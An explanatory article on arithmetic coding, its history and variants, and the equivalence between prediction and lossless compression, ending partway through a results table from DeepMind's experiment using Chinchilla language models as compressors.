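# Arithmetic coding and the equivalence of prediction and compression

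## How arithmetic coding turns probabilities into bits

Arithmetic coding is a method of lossless compression, which shortens data so that the original can be restored exactly. A program called a predictor first gives a probability to every possible next symbol (a letter, a byte, the colour of a pixel) based on the symbols so far. The arithmetic coder then uses those probabilities and the symbol that actually came next to produce bits. *Data Compression Explained*, an online book, similarly divides every compression algorithm into a model and a coder. Its example of a lossless code is Morse, which gives common letters such as E and T the shortest signals and J and Q some of the longest. The part of a compressor that produces the bits is called an entropy coder, and arithmetic coding is one kind.

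### Ideal code length and entropy

The ideal code length for a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits. This is one bit for a symbol with probability 1/2, two bits for one with probability 1/4, and ten bits for one with probability 1/1024.

The ideal code length for a symbol of probability p, −log₂ p bits, follows from a limit on code words. If the bits 011 stand for a symbol, no other code word may begin with 011, or the decoder could not tell where one word stops and the next starts. A code word of L bits therefore uses up a fraction 2^−L of all possible bit strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities also add up to 1, and the average length is smallest when each symbol's fraction equals its probability, which makes L equal to −log₂ p. *Introduction to Arithmetic Coding* (Said, 2004) gives ideal lengths for English text of 2.7 bits for a space, which has a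 probability of about 0.15, 3.3 bits for an "e" and 11.1 bits for a "z".

Entropy is the average of these lengths when the probabilities are the true ones:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits than this on average. For English letters treated as independent, Said puts the figure at about 4 bits per letter, half the 8 bits of an ordinary text file. Good text compressors get well below 4 because letters depend on their neighbours, but that gain comes from the predictor. The coder only has to reach the ideal lengths that the predictor's probabilities imply, and these are hardly ever whole numbers of bits.

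### Why Huffman coding falls short

Before arithmetic coding, the best-known entropy coder was Huffman coding, which David Huffman published in 1952. It builds a table with one code word per symbol, and no other table of that kind has a shorter average code length. Because every code word has a whole number of bits, Huffman coding reaches the entropy only if all the probabilities are powers of 1/2. Otherwise it can waste up to one bit per symbol. Still, Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987), in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, complained of a widespread belief that nobody could improve on Huffman coding.

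A Huffman code often wastes few bits. For six symbols with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it averages 2.5 bits per symbol against an entropy of about 2.45. It wastes much more when one symbol is nearly certain. If a source has two symbols with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, their ideal lengths are 0.0145 and 6.64 bits, and the entropy is about 0.08 bits per symbol. A Huffman code must use one bit for each symbol, so a million symbols take a million bits when about 81,000 would be enough.

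Coding symbols in blocks narrows the gap slowly. Coding in pairs reduces the average code length in this example to about 0.51 bits per symbol, still more than six times the entropy. Duda (2013) reports in *Asymmetric numeral systems* that, for three equally likely symbols, a Huffman coder has to group them in tens to get within about 0.003 bits of the entropy, which requires a table of 59,049 entries. The table also goes out of date whenever the probabilities change, which happens at every symbol if the predictor uses context. Better prediction makes Huffman coding compare less well with the entropy because, as Witten and colleagues point out, it is least efficient when probabilities are close to one, and sophisticated predictors often give such probabilities (for a "u" after a "q", say).

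### The interval algorithm

Arithmetic coding assigns the whole message an interval of numbers between 0 and 1, instead of giving each symbol its own code word. The compressed file is a binary fraction that identifies this interval.

1. Start with the interval [0, 1), meaning all numbers from 0 up to but not including 1.
2. Get the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol. Cut the current interval into one piece per possible symbol, in a fixed order, with widths in proportion to the probabilities.
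3. Keep the piece that belongs to the symbol that actually came, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the message, then write out enough bits to identify the interval that is left.

Let b be the bottom of the interval and w its width. Let p(s) be the probability of the symbol s, and c(s) the total probability of the symbols that come before it in the fixed order. Each step replaces b with b + c(s)·w and w with p(s)·w.

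The final width w is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the symbols that occurred. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so −log₂ w is the sum of the symbols' ideal code lengths. A symbol with probability 0.99 shrinks the interval by 1 per cent and adds 0.0145 bits to the total. The coder does not round each symbol's code length up to a whole bit.

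Said gives another reason for making the widths equal to the probabilities. The output of an optimal code has no pattern left in it, so the fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a fifth of all messages start with a certain symbol, a fifth of the fractions must lie in that symbol's piece, so the piece must be 0.2 wide.

Witten and colleagues illustrate the method by encoding the message "eaii!" with a six-symbol alphabet and a predictor whose probabilities never change: a 0.2, e 0.3, i 0.1, o 0.2, u 0.1 and ! 0.1. The symbols divide the starting interval in that order, with [0, 0.2) for a, [0.2, 0.5) for e, [0.5, 0.6) for i, [0.6, 0.8) for o, [0.8, 0.9) for u and [0.9, 1) for the exclamation mark.

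| Symbol | Interval after coding it | Width | Ideal length so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | [0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| e | [0.2, 0.5) | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| a | [0.2, 0.26) | 0.06 | 4.06 |
| i | [0.23, 0.236) | 0.006 | 7.38 |
| i | [0.233, 0.2336) | 0.0006 | 10.70 |
| ! | [0.23354, 0.2336) | 0.00006 | 14.02 |

In the second line, coding "a" narrows the interval for "e", which is 0.3 wide, to its first fifth. A fifth of 0.3 is 0.06, so the new interval runs from 0.2 to 0.26.

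Fifteen bits identify the final interval, which runs from 0.23354 to 0.2336. The string 001110111100101, read as a binary fraction, is 7653/32768, or about 0.233551. Whatever bits follow, the value stays below 7654/32768, or about 0.233582, and so remains inside the interval. Fourteen bits are not enough, because although the value of 00111011110011 is also inside the interval, it could rise to 0.23364, outside the interval, if the decoder read further bits that belonged to something else.

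To decode, the receiver needs the same probabilities and repeats the same subdivision. The fraction 0.233551 lies in the piece for "e", so the first symbol is "e". The decoder then subtracts the bottom of that piece from the fraction and divides by the piece's width. The result, (0.233551 − 0.2)/0.3, is about 0.112, which lies in the piece for "a". Repeating the operation with each new symbol's piece gives 0.559 for "i", 0.592 for another "i", and 0.918 for the exclamation mark.

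Encoding these five symbols took fifteen bits, but a predictor that gave each of the six symbols in the alphabet a probability of 1/6 would have needed only 12.9. The code is longer because the predictor used here gives "i" a low probability, and "i" appears twice in the message. If the probabilities matched the letter frequencies in the message, the ideal length would fall to 9.6 bits. The coder works correctly as long as every symbol in the message has a nonzero probability, but poor predictions make the code longer.

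### Why the overhead stays below two bits

The code for "eaii!" was 15 bits long, about one bit more than the ideal 14.02. The excess is always less than two bits, however long the message. Let w be the final width of the interval, and let k be the smallest whole number for which 2^−k is at most w/2. Then k exceeds the ideal length, −log₂ w, by less than two. The bit strings of length k divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width 2^−k. The first cell boundary at or above the bottom of the interval is less than one cell width away, so the cell that starts there ends less than two cell widths from the bottom. The interval is at least two cell widths wide, so it contains that whole cell, and the cell's k-bit string can serve as the code. In the example k is 16, but 15 bits are enough because a cell of width 2^−15 happens to lie inside the interval.

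Moffat, Neal and Witten give the same bound of −log₂ w + 2 bits in *Arithmetic Coding Revisited* (1998). Huffman coding can lose up to a bit on every symbol, whereas arithmetic coding loses at most two bits over the whole message, which is two millionths of a bit per symbol for a message of a million symbols.

### Running on ordinary integers

The algorithm is impractical if implemented literally. The ends of the interval need more digits with every symbol, so a file that compresses to a million bits would need arithmetic on numbers a million bits long. The encoder also would not output anything until the end of the message.

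The encoder can solve both problems by sending each binary digit as soon as it is settled and then rescaling the interval. Once the whole interval lies below 1/2, every number in it starts with the binary digit 0, and later narrowing can't change that. The encoder sends the 0 and doubles both ends of the interval, which stretches the lower half of the range to full size. If the whole interval lies at or above 1/2, the encoder sends a 1, subtracts 1/2 from both ends and then doubles them. This removes the settled digits from the calculation, so the numbers stay the same size. The decoder rescales at the same moments, dropping used bits from one end of a fixed-size window and reading new ones in at the other.

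This rule does not help when the interval gets small but still contains the midpoint. In the example, "e" leaves the interval [0.2, 0.5), so the encoder sends a 0 and rescales to [0.4, 1). Then "a" narrows this to [0.4, 0.52), which contains the midpoint. The next bit could still be a 0 or a 1, so the encoder cannot send anything yet. If the interval kept shrinking around the midpoint, it would cause a problem called underflow. The interval's two ends, stored as integers, would come so close together that some symbol's piece rounded to nothing, and the encoder could not continue if that symbol came up.

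The program that Witten and colleagues printed solves this problem by delaying some bits. When the interval straddles the midpoint but lies wholly between 1/4 and 3/4, the next two bits must be 01 or 10. Which pair is not yet determined, but the second bit will be the opposite of the first. The encoder therefore stretches the middle half of the range to full size immediately and adds one to a count of pending opposite bits. Here [0.4, 0.52) becomes [0.3, 0.54) and then [0.1, 0.58), with two bits pending. The following "i" narrows that to [0.34, 0.388), which lies below 1/2, so the encoder sends a 0 and then the two pending 1s. Over the whole message, the encoder sends thirteen bits, then adds 01 to select a quarter of the range that lies inside the remaining interval. This produces the same fifteen-bit string as before.

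In the 1987 program, the ends of the interval are 16-bit integers, from 0 to 65,535. The probabilities are whole-number counts that add up to at most 16,383. After rescaling, the interval always covers more than a quarter of the range, or more than 16,384 integers, so every symbol with a count of at least 1 gets at least one integer. The products in the calculation stay below 2^30 and fit into 32-bit arithmetic.

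Some runs of symbols can still delay the output. Savari and Gallager (1992), in *Arithmetic Coding for Finite-State Noiseless Channels*, consider three equally likely symbols and a message that repeats the middle one. The interval keeps narrowing around 1/2, so the encoder can never determine the next bit. They propose moving the end of such an interval to 1/2 and giving the freed strip to the neighbouring symbol. Moffat and colleagues keep the count of pending bits and let the program stop with an error if the count grows too large, which only an extremely long and badly predicted run could cause.

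The decoder also has to determine where the message ends. The number 0, for example, lies in the intervals for "a", "aa" and "aaa". Witten and colleagues therefore reserve a symbol that occurs only at the end, such as the exclamation mark in "eaii!". In their program, it is a 257th symbol added to the 256 possible bytes. It needs a share of every interval because the message might stop at any point, but the share is tiny because the symbol has a count of 1 out of several thousand.

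Rounding makes the pieces of the interval slightly too wide or too narrow. The decoder rounds in exactly the same way, so it still recovers the message intact, and the only effect is a slightly longer output. Duda's paper gives the loss per symbol as roughly 0.72 Σ ε²/p, where ε is the error in each probability p. The loss is small because it grows with the square of the error, so making the errors ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller. Witten and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.0001 bits per symbol from fixed-length arithmetic. Keeping the counts under their ceiling added more, though still less than 0.25 per cent of the output on files of 100,000 to a million bytes.

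Other implementations lose more. *Techniques for Inverted Index Compression* (2019) reports a loss of up to 0.02 bits per symbol for one practical coder. Moffat and colleagues tested a faster coder with cruder division on 20 megabytes of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose entropy is 4.88 bits per character when characters are taken one at a time. With 20-bit numbers for the interval and 14-bit counts, they got 4.89 bits per character. Cutting the interval to 16 bits, only two more than the counts, raised this to 5.12. The programmer can therefore make the loss negligible by using a few extra bits of precision.

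### How the method became practical

Peter Elias had the interval idea by the early 1960s, before any usable coder existed, and Norman Abramson described it briefly in a 1963 textbook. Elias did not publish it, because it needed arithmetic of unlimited precision. According to Savari and Gallager, Frederick Jelinek gave a fuller account in 1968 and showed that coding arbitrarily long messages this way requires infinite precision.

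Two people found ways around the precision problem in 1976. Rissanen, at IBM, published the first arithmetic code to avoid it in *Generalized Kraft Inequality and Arithmetic Coding*. His code leaves a small part of the available code space unused, which lets it work with rational numbers of limited size. Its output length per symbol comes within a chosen margin ε of the entropy, without grouping symbols into blocks. But the code packs the message into an ever larger whole number and decodes the last symbol first, so a receiver needs the entire message before recovering its beginning. Richard Pasco, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used similar ideas to build a practical code that decodes symbols in the order they were encoded. This is closer to Elias's original scheme, and the coder described above works the same way.

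Few people used arithmetic coding for another decade. Moffat and colleagues recall that many saw it "more as a curiosity than a practical coding technique". Said blames the amount of computation it required, the patents on the most efficient versions, and implementations that were hard to understand. The 1987 paper by Witten and colleagues addressed the last problem by printing a complete program in C. It also compared the program with a Unix program that used adaptive Huffman coding, which updates its code table as it reads the file. Both programs predicted each character from its frequency so far. On 100,000 bytes of English, the arithmetic coder produced 57,718 bytes and the Huffman program 57,781, but the arithmetic coder took 214 microseconds per byte to encode and the Huffman program took 550. The sizes differed more on an artificial file that repeated "aaaabaaaac" ten thousand times,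 which arithmetic coding compressed to 12,092 bytes, less than one bit per character, and adaptive Huffman coding to 16,257.

So the case for the new method in 1987 rested at least as much on speed as on compressed size, at least for ordinary text and a simple predictor. Some readers overlooked how simple the predictor was. Moffat and colleagues report that several people typed in the printed program and were disappointed that it compressed worse than Compress, a widely available utility. The coder was nearly optimal, but the two predictors supplied with it were only illustrations.

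The 1998 revision did the division before the multiplications, which removed one slow operation from the encoder and two from the decoder, and in its fastest form roughly doubled the speed. It also warned that when the probabilities are fixed in advance and no symbol is very common, a Huffman coder loses little compression and runs several times faster. *Techniques for Inverted Index Compression* points out that a decoder also cannot start in the middle of an arithmetic-coded stream. Patents also continued to discourage its use. The compression program bzip2 switched from arithmetic coding to Huffman coding because of them, and nearly all JPEG images still use Huffman codes although the standard allows either.

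### Range coding and asymmetric numeral systems

Later variants mostly aim at speed. Range coding, which G. N. N. Martin described in 1979, narrows an interval in the same way but usually sends settled digits a byte at a time rather than a bit. Asymmetric numeral systems, which Duda invented, replace the two numbers that describe an interval with a single whole number x. Coding a symbol of probability p changes x to roughly x/p, which adds −log₂ p bits to its size. For example, if a 1 has probability 0.3, coding a 1 moves x from 8 to 26, and coding a 0 after that moves it only to 38. The decoder recovers the symbols in reverse order, as in Rissanen's code of 1976, so encoders usually work through the data backwards. For a fixed set of probabilities, the procedure fits into a table of a few kilobytes. Duda reported in 2013 that one such implementation decoded about 50 per cent faster than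 a fast Huffman decoder, with compression close to that of arithmetic coding. The JPEG XL image format now uses the method, as does the Zstandard compressor, which the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser include. Video compression still uses a version of arithmetic coding specialised for two-symbol alphabets.

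## How a predictor becomes a compressor, and a compressor a predictor

With a good entropy coder, the size of a compressed file depends almost entirely on the predictor. For a file of n symbols, x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole file into one factor per symbol:

P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next, based on all the earlier ones. The ideal code length of the whole file is therefore the sum of the predictor's losses at each step:

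−log₂ P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = Σ −log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

The average loss per symbol is the log loss, or cross-entropy. Developers pre-train language models to minimise this quantity, so the standard training objective already maximises compression, as *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out.

### How the decoder keeps up

The decoder gets the same probabilities as the encoder by running its own copy of the predictor on the symbols it has already recovered. Before the first symbol, both copies have an empty history, so they produce the same probabilities. The decoder uses these probabilities and the compressed bits to recover the first symbol, adds it to the history, and runs the predictor again for the second. This works as long as the encoder's predictor never uses a symbol the decoder has not yet recovered.

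An adaptive predictor can therefore learn from the file as it goes. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the encoder does not have to send what was learned. A pre-trained predictor learns before coding starts, so the decoder must already have it or receive it separately.

A simple adaptive predictor for strings of 0s and 1s gives each symbol the probability (count + 1)/(total + 2), where "count" is how often that symbol has occurred so far and "total" is the number of symbols so far. On the string 0001 it works like this:

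| Symbols so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Next symbol | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 00 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 000 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1 | 2.32 |

The string's probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, and its ideal code length is 4.32 bits. Its interval is [0.2, 0.25), which the five bits 00111 identify, since they stand for 7/32, about 0.219. A decoder that knows there are four symbols compares 0.219 with the boundary between the pieces for 0 and 1, which is at 1/2 for the first symbol, then 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The number lies below the first three boundaries and above the last, so the symbols are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The decoder can calculate each later boundary only after recovering the symbol before it.

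The rule takes five bits to encode the four-bit string, but it does better on longer strings. For any string of 1,000 symbols that contains 100 ones, the rule gives an ideal code length of about 474 bits. A predictor that gave 1 a probability of 0.1 from the start would need 469 bits, so learning the proportion from the file adds only about five bits.

### The cost of a wrong predictor

Suppose symbols occur with true probabilities p, but the predictor gives them probabilities q. Each symbol costs −log₂ q bits and turns up with frequency p, so the expected length per symbol is

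Σ p log₂(1/q) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictor is exactly right and positive otherwise. It is the number of bits per symbol that an inaccurate predictor wastes.

For a source with two symbols of probability 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.469 bits per symbol. Coding with a predictor that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 takes 0.677 bits per symbol, which wastes 0.208. If the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the predictor gives 0.9 and 0.1, the waste is only 0.103 bits. Overconfidence wastes more here because the rare symbol appears ten times as often as predicted and takes 6.64 bits to encode each time.

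A predictor that gives zero probability to something that happens has infinite loss, however accurate it is otherwise. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a simple safeguard, averaging the predictor's probability for each whole message with the message's probability under a uniform distribution. This at most halves the probability of any message, so it adds at most one bit to the message's code.

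### From PPM to context mixing

The counting rule ignores the order of the symbols. On English text, such a rule would learn how common "u" is, but not that "u" nearly always follows "q". Prediction by partial matching (PPM), which John Cleary and Ian Witten published in 1984, keeps separate counts for each context, meaning the last few symbols. It starts with the longest context that has occurred before, up to a set limit.

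Suppose "th" has occurred nine times, followed seven times by "e" and twice by "a". One version of PPM gives "e" a probability of 7/10 and "a" 2/10, and reserves 1/10 for an escape symbol, used for any letter that hasn't yet followed "th". If the next letter is "r", the encoder codes the escape, which takes 3.3 bits, and moves to the shorter context "h". If "r" has never followed "h" either, it codes another escape and falls back on plain letter frequencies. The probability of "r" is the product of the probabilities of the escapes and the probability of "r" in the final context.

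PPM uses one context at a time, but later methods combine several. Context-tree weighting, from 1995, mixes the predictions of many models that each look back a different distance. Matt Mahoney's PAQ programs use context mixing, which combines many models of different kinds. Delétang and colleagues note that some of PAQ8's models match contexts with gaps, which PPM cannot do.

Later versions of PAQ predict one bit at a time. They convert each model's probability p into ln(p/(1 − p)), take a weighted sum of the results, and convert the sum back into a probability. This gives confident models more influence than ordinary averaging would. If one model gives 0.99, another gives 0.5 and each has a weight of one half, the result is 0.91, whereas the plain average is 0.745. After each bit, the program adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the decoder makes the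 same adjustments.

Byron Knoll's cmix adds still more models, including a neural network that learns from the file as it goes. According to *Cadence* (Tacconelli, 2026), cmix and NNCP (a compressor built around a neural network) showed that adaptive prediction plus arithmetic coding gives state-of-the-art lossless compression, though at very low speed.

### From code lengths to probabilities

A compressor can also serve as a predictor, because an ideal code uses L bits for an outcome of probability 2^−L. To predict the next symbol, we append each possible symbol to the text so far, compress each version, and make the symbol's probability proportional to 2^−L, where L is the compressed length in bits. If three possible symbols give lengths of 100, 102 and 103 bits, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/8, which gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09.

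For whole messages, Goldberg and colleagues give an exact formula for the quality of the resulting predictor. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true source is

(average code length − entropy) + log₂ Z

where Z is the sum of 2^−L over all possible messages. If no code word is the beginning of another, Z is at most 1 and its logarithm is at most zero. The predictor then wastes no more bits than the compressor did.

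Predicting one symbol at a time with an everyday compressor works much less well. Delétang and colleagues tried it with gzip, which replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and then applies Huffman coding. They took photographs 500 pixels wide and 290 high, supplied the left half of each row, and used gzip's code lengths to generate the right half pixel by pixel, treating each row separately. They did the same with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. Neither produced coherent pictures, but gzip's were much noisier. Chinchilla's continuations looked plausible at first, then got worse as errors accumulated.

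One reason for gzip's poor output is that it saves space on repeated strings of several bytes, so a test of single bytes can miss a continuation that would compress well as a whole. Barry (2026) explains another reason in *Can gzip be a language model?*: the compressed output is a whole number of bytes, so adding one byte to the input often leaves its length unchanged. Suppose 20 of the 256 possible next bytes leave the length unchanged and the other 236 add one byte to it. One byte is eight bits, so each of the 20 gets 2^8, or 256, times the weight of each of the others. The rounding hides any differences among the 20, so each gets a probability of about 4.8 per cent, while each of the others gets about 0.02 per cent.

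Barry got better results by comparing continuations several bytes long. The program keeps the most compressible candidates, extends each by every byte that occurs in the sample text, and repeats this before choosing a whole span. With Shakespeare as the sample, it produced speakers' names in the right format and lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel". Barry shows example output rather than a measured loss, but the improvement suggests that some of the earlier noise came from the byte-by-byte conversion and not from gzip's weakness.

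### What order-preserving compression guarantees

Even a compressor that measured its output in whole bits would introduce an error at every step. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the example of a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. If the weights have to be powers of two, the nearest available probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which wastes 0.014 bits per symbol, or 140 bits over 10,000 symbols.

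Their own construction avoids this by working with the code for complete messages. It requires a monotone compressor, meaning one that preserves alphabetical order: if one message comes before another, so does its code word. They prove a result in each direction:

- Given a predictor whose expected loss on a message is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a monotone compressor whose expected output is within δ + 2 bits. Arithmetic coding does this, because it lays out the messages' intervals in order.
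- Given a monotone compressor whose expected output is within δ bits of the entropy, one can build a predictor whose expected loss is also within δ bits.

Both results concern averages over complete messages from a fixed source. No code word may be the beginning of another, and all the programs must run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the message length.

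The second construction feeds random bits to the decoder. A code word of L bits appears at the start of a random string with probability 2^−L, so the decoder outputs its message with at least that probability. Because the code preserves order, the random strings that decode to messages beginning with "th" form one unbroken range. A binary search finds the ends of this range, and the width of the range gives the probability of "th". Dividing the width for "the" by the width for "th" gives the probability that "e" follows "th".

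Without monotonicity, the guarantee fails if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Mazor and colleagues construct a counterexample from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that no fast program can distinguish from random ones. Each message consists of the 2n bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, which takes n bits, equal to the message's entropy. A fast predictor that reads from left to right can't find any pattern in the first 2n bits, so it wastes about n bits or more. If the seed came first, the predictor could compute the rest from it.

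If one-way functions do not exist, even in a slightly weaker form, any efficient near-optimal compressor yields a near-optimal predictor with a small additional error. Mazor and colleagues argue that the need for monotonicity explains why predictors built from ordinary compressors have performed poorly. That need does explain why gzip comes with no guarantee. But the counterexample is a specially built cryptographic source, and the rounding and weak compression are already plenty of reason for the noisy photographs gzip generates.

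Goldberg and colleagues describe computational limits in both directions. A fast program that generates typical messages from a source is not enough to compress them, because finding one message's probability may require counting an exponential number of random inputs. Under a plausible assumption in complexity theory, some such sources have no fast encoder that compresses close to the entropy. A next-symbol predictor avoids this problem because arithmetic coding needs only the next-symbol probabilities at each position in the actual message.

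In the other direction, calculating Z for whole messages can require summing exponentially many terms. Predicting one short block at a time keeps the sum small, but a good overall compression rate does not guarantee accurate probabilities at each step. Goldberg and colleagues report a result by Hirahara and Nanashima that a fast program can generate a source's messages one symbol at a time, to a fixed accuracy, if and only if each block has a short, quickly decodable description given the earlier blocks. The running time rises steeply with the accuracy required, and the theory does not yet give guarantees for actual language models.

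### When the two sides compute different probabilities

In practice, the encoder and decoder may not get the same probabilities from the same predictor. A predictor based on counts works with whole numbers, so every computer gets the same result. Neural networks use rounded fractions, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the graphics processor, the software, or the number of inputs processed together. A small difference in the probabilities moves the boundaries between the pieces of the interval. If the compressed number falls between the encoder's boundary and the decoder's, the decoder recovers the wrong symbol, and all its later predictions are based on the wrong history.

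Tacconelli measured the problem in a compressor based on TimesFM-3, a Google model that forecasts series of numbers. The forecasts changed slightly when the model processed eight series together instead of one, and none of the software settings tried removed the difference. They also differed between a graphics processor and an ordinary processor. The compressor rounds forecast errors to a coarse grid, so it could tolerate most of these differences, but Tacconelli estimates that five years of hourly data would still have about a 26 per cent chance of failing to decode on the other type of processor.

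*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, January 2026) presents a remedy called PMATIC. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a fixed number of bits and codes these one at a time. It divides the range of probabilities from 0 to 1 into equal bins. If the encoder's probability is safely inside a bin, the encoder sends a helper bit of 0, and the encoder and decoder both use the bin's central value. If the probability is close to a boundary, the encoder sends a 1, and both use the boundary value.

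Suppose the bins are 0.25 wide, the tolerance is 0.01, and the encoder computes 0.300 while the decoder computes 0.305. Both numbers are in the bin from 0.25 to 0.5, so both sides use 0.375. If they instead compute 0.252 and 0.248, the numbers fall in different bins, but the helper bit makes both sides use 0.25. Adler and Tang prove that decoding always succeeds if the difference stays within the tolerance and the bins are more than four times as wide as the tolerance.

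A test of PMATIC used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro and decode them on another with a different chip. Ordinary arithmetic coding recovered none of the files. PMATIC also failed on every file with a tolerance of 0.001, but it recovered all of them with a tolerance of 0.01.

That reliability made the compressed text much larger. On about 10 megabytes of Wikipedia text, the compression rate (compressed size divided by original size) rose from 7.8 per cent with ordinary arithmetic coding to 24.9 per cent with the 0.01 tolerance. Most of the increase comes from bits that the model could predict almost perfectly. Llama's vocabulary requires 17 bits per token, and with bins this wide, even a completely predictable bit gets a probability of only 0.875, so encoding it takes 0.19 bits.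 Its helper bit takes another 0.12. A completely predictable token therefore takes about 5.3 bits instead of almost none. Adler and Tang found that helper bits were 1 far less often than they had assumed in their code, so better estimates of that frequency could recover some of the loss. Another option is software that makes neural networks give identical results everywhere, but it runs more slowly.

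### Probabilities, not single guesses

A predictor can make good guesses and still compress badly, because code length depends on the probabilities it assigns. In the earlier example, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct and overconfident predictors would both guess the same symbol every time and be right 90 per cent of the time. But coding with the overconfident predictor takes 0.677 bits per symbol, compared with 0.469 for the correct one. Good compression requires probabilities that are calibrated, so that events given a probability of 0.9 happen about 90 per cent of the time, and as specific as the data allow.

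*Lossless Compression* (Wan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proposes compression as a test for time-series models because the usual tests, such as forecasting and anomaly detection, do not rigorously measure whether a model captures the full range of likely values.

Even a large improvement in forecasting may save few bits. On hourly page views of English Wikipedia, Tacconelli found that the forecasting model TimesFM-3 had an average error of 113,608 views, against 171,507 for a simple linear predictor. This 1.51-fold reduction in error saved only log₂ 1.51, or 0.6 bits, out of about 20 bits per value. Across 12 series, most of them artificial, the median saving over the best conventional predictor was 0.03 per cent.

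This result arises because code length depends on the logarithm of the error. Halving the typical error saves one bit per value, so halving a 20-bit code would require errors about a thousand times smaller. Poor calibration does not explain the result, because Tacconelli passed every predictor's errors through the same adaptive coder, which learned their spread from the data. TimesFM-3's training data included Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, which should have helped it on those series.

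Accurate forecasts saved more space when Tacconelli switched to lossy compression, which allowed a small error in each restored value. A forecast within the permitted error takes almost no bits to correct. On electricity demand and subway ridership from 2026, the median saving was 21.4 per cent, excluding the initial data the model needs before it can start forecasting.

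## Language models used as compressors

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues used DeepMind's Chinchilla language models with an arithmetic coder to compress a gigabyte each of text, photographs and speech. The largest model beat PNG and FLAC, the usual lossless formats for images and audio, even though its training data was mainly text. But the compressed sizes did not include the model itself, which was 140 times the size of each dataset.

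### The DeepMind experiment

The three Chinchilla models had 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training. They were trained beforehand, and their weights did not change during compression. The team also trained three smaller models, with 200,000 to 3.2 million parameters, on enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia test file. All six were Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

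The text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a March 2006 dump of English Wikipedia. The images were greyscale patches of 32 × 64 pixels from the ImageNet collection, with one byte per pixel. The speech came from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, and the team reduced each 16-bit sample to 8 bits.

A Transformer can use only a limited stretch of preceding data, called its context, so the team divided the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk separately. Moving the context along one byte at a time would have kept the history, but the models were already very slow. The team ran the baselines, gzip, LZMA2 (the compressor in 7-Zip), PNG and FLAC, on both the chunks and the whole data sets.

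Chinchilla accepts only text, so the team had to convert pixels and audio samples into characters. A byte has 256 possible values but ASCII has only 128 characters, so they halved each value and stored the dropped bit separately. Because that one bit in eight stayed uncompressed, Chinchilla could not compress images or speech below 12.5 per cent of their original size. In the text data, only special characters needed an extra bit.

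Chinchilla's tokenizer then grouped the characters into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. For each position, the team had the model's probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens and rescaled them to add up to 1. Those 100 tokens cover nearly all the probability, but a working compressor would also need a way to encode any other token, such as PPM's escape symbol.

### Results with and without the weights

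The table gives compression rates in per cent, so lower is better. The adjusted rates include the model's weights in the compressed size, at two bytes per parameter. The conventional programs take up a few kilobytes at most, so their rates stay the same.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, adjusted | Images, adjusted | Speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole data | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
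| LZMA2, whole data | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, whole data | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, whole data | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| gzip, chunks | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| LZMA2, chunks | 50.0 | 62.4 | 38.2 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 38.2 |
| PNG, chunks | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC, chunks | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
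| Transformer 200K | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 | 30.9 | 194.0 | 146.6 |
| Transformer 800K | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 | 21.9 | 185.3 | 131.3 |
| Transformer 3.2M | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 | 262.2 | 224.9 |
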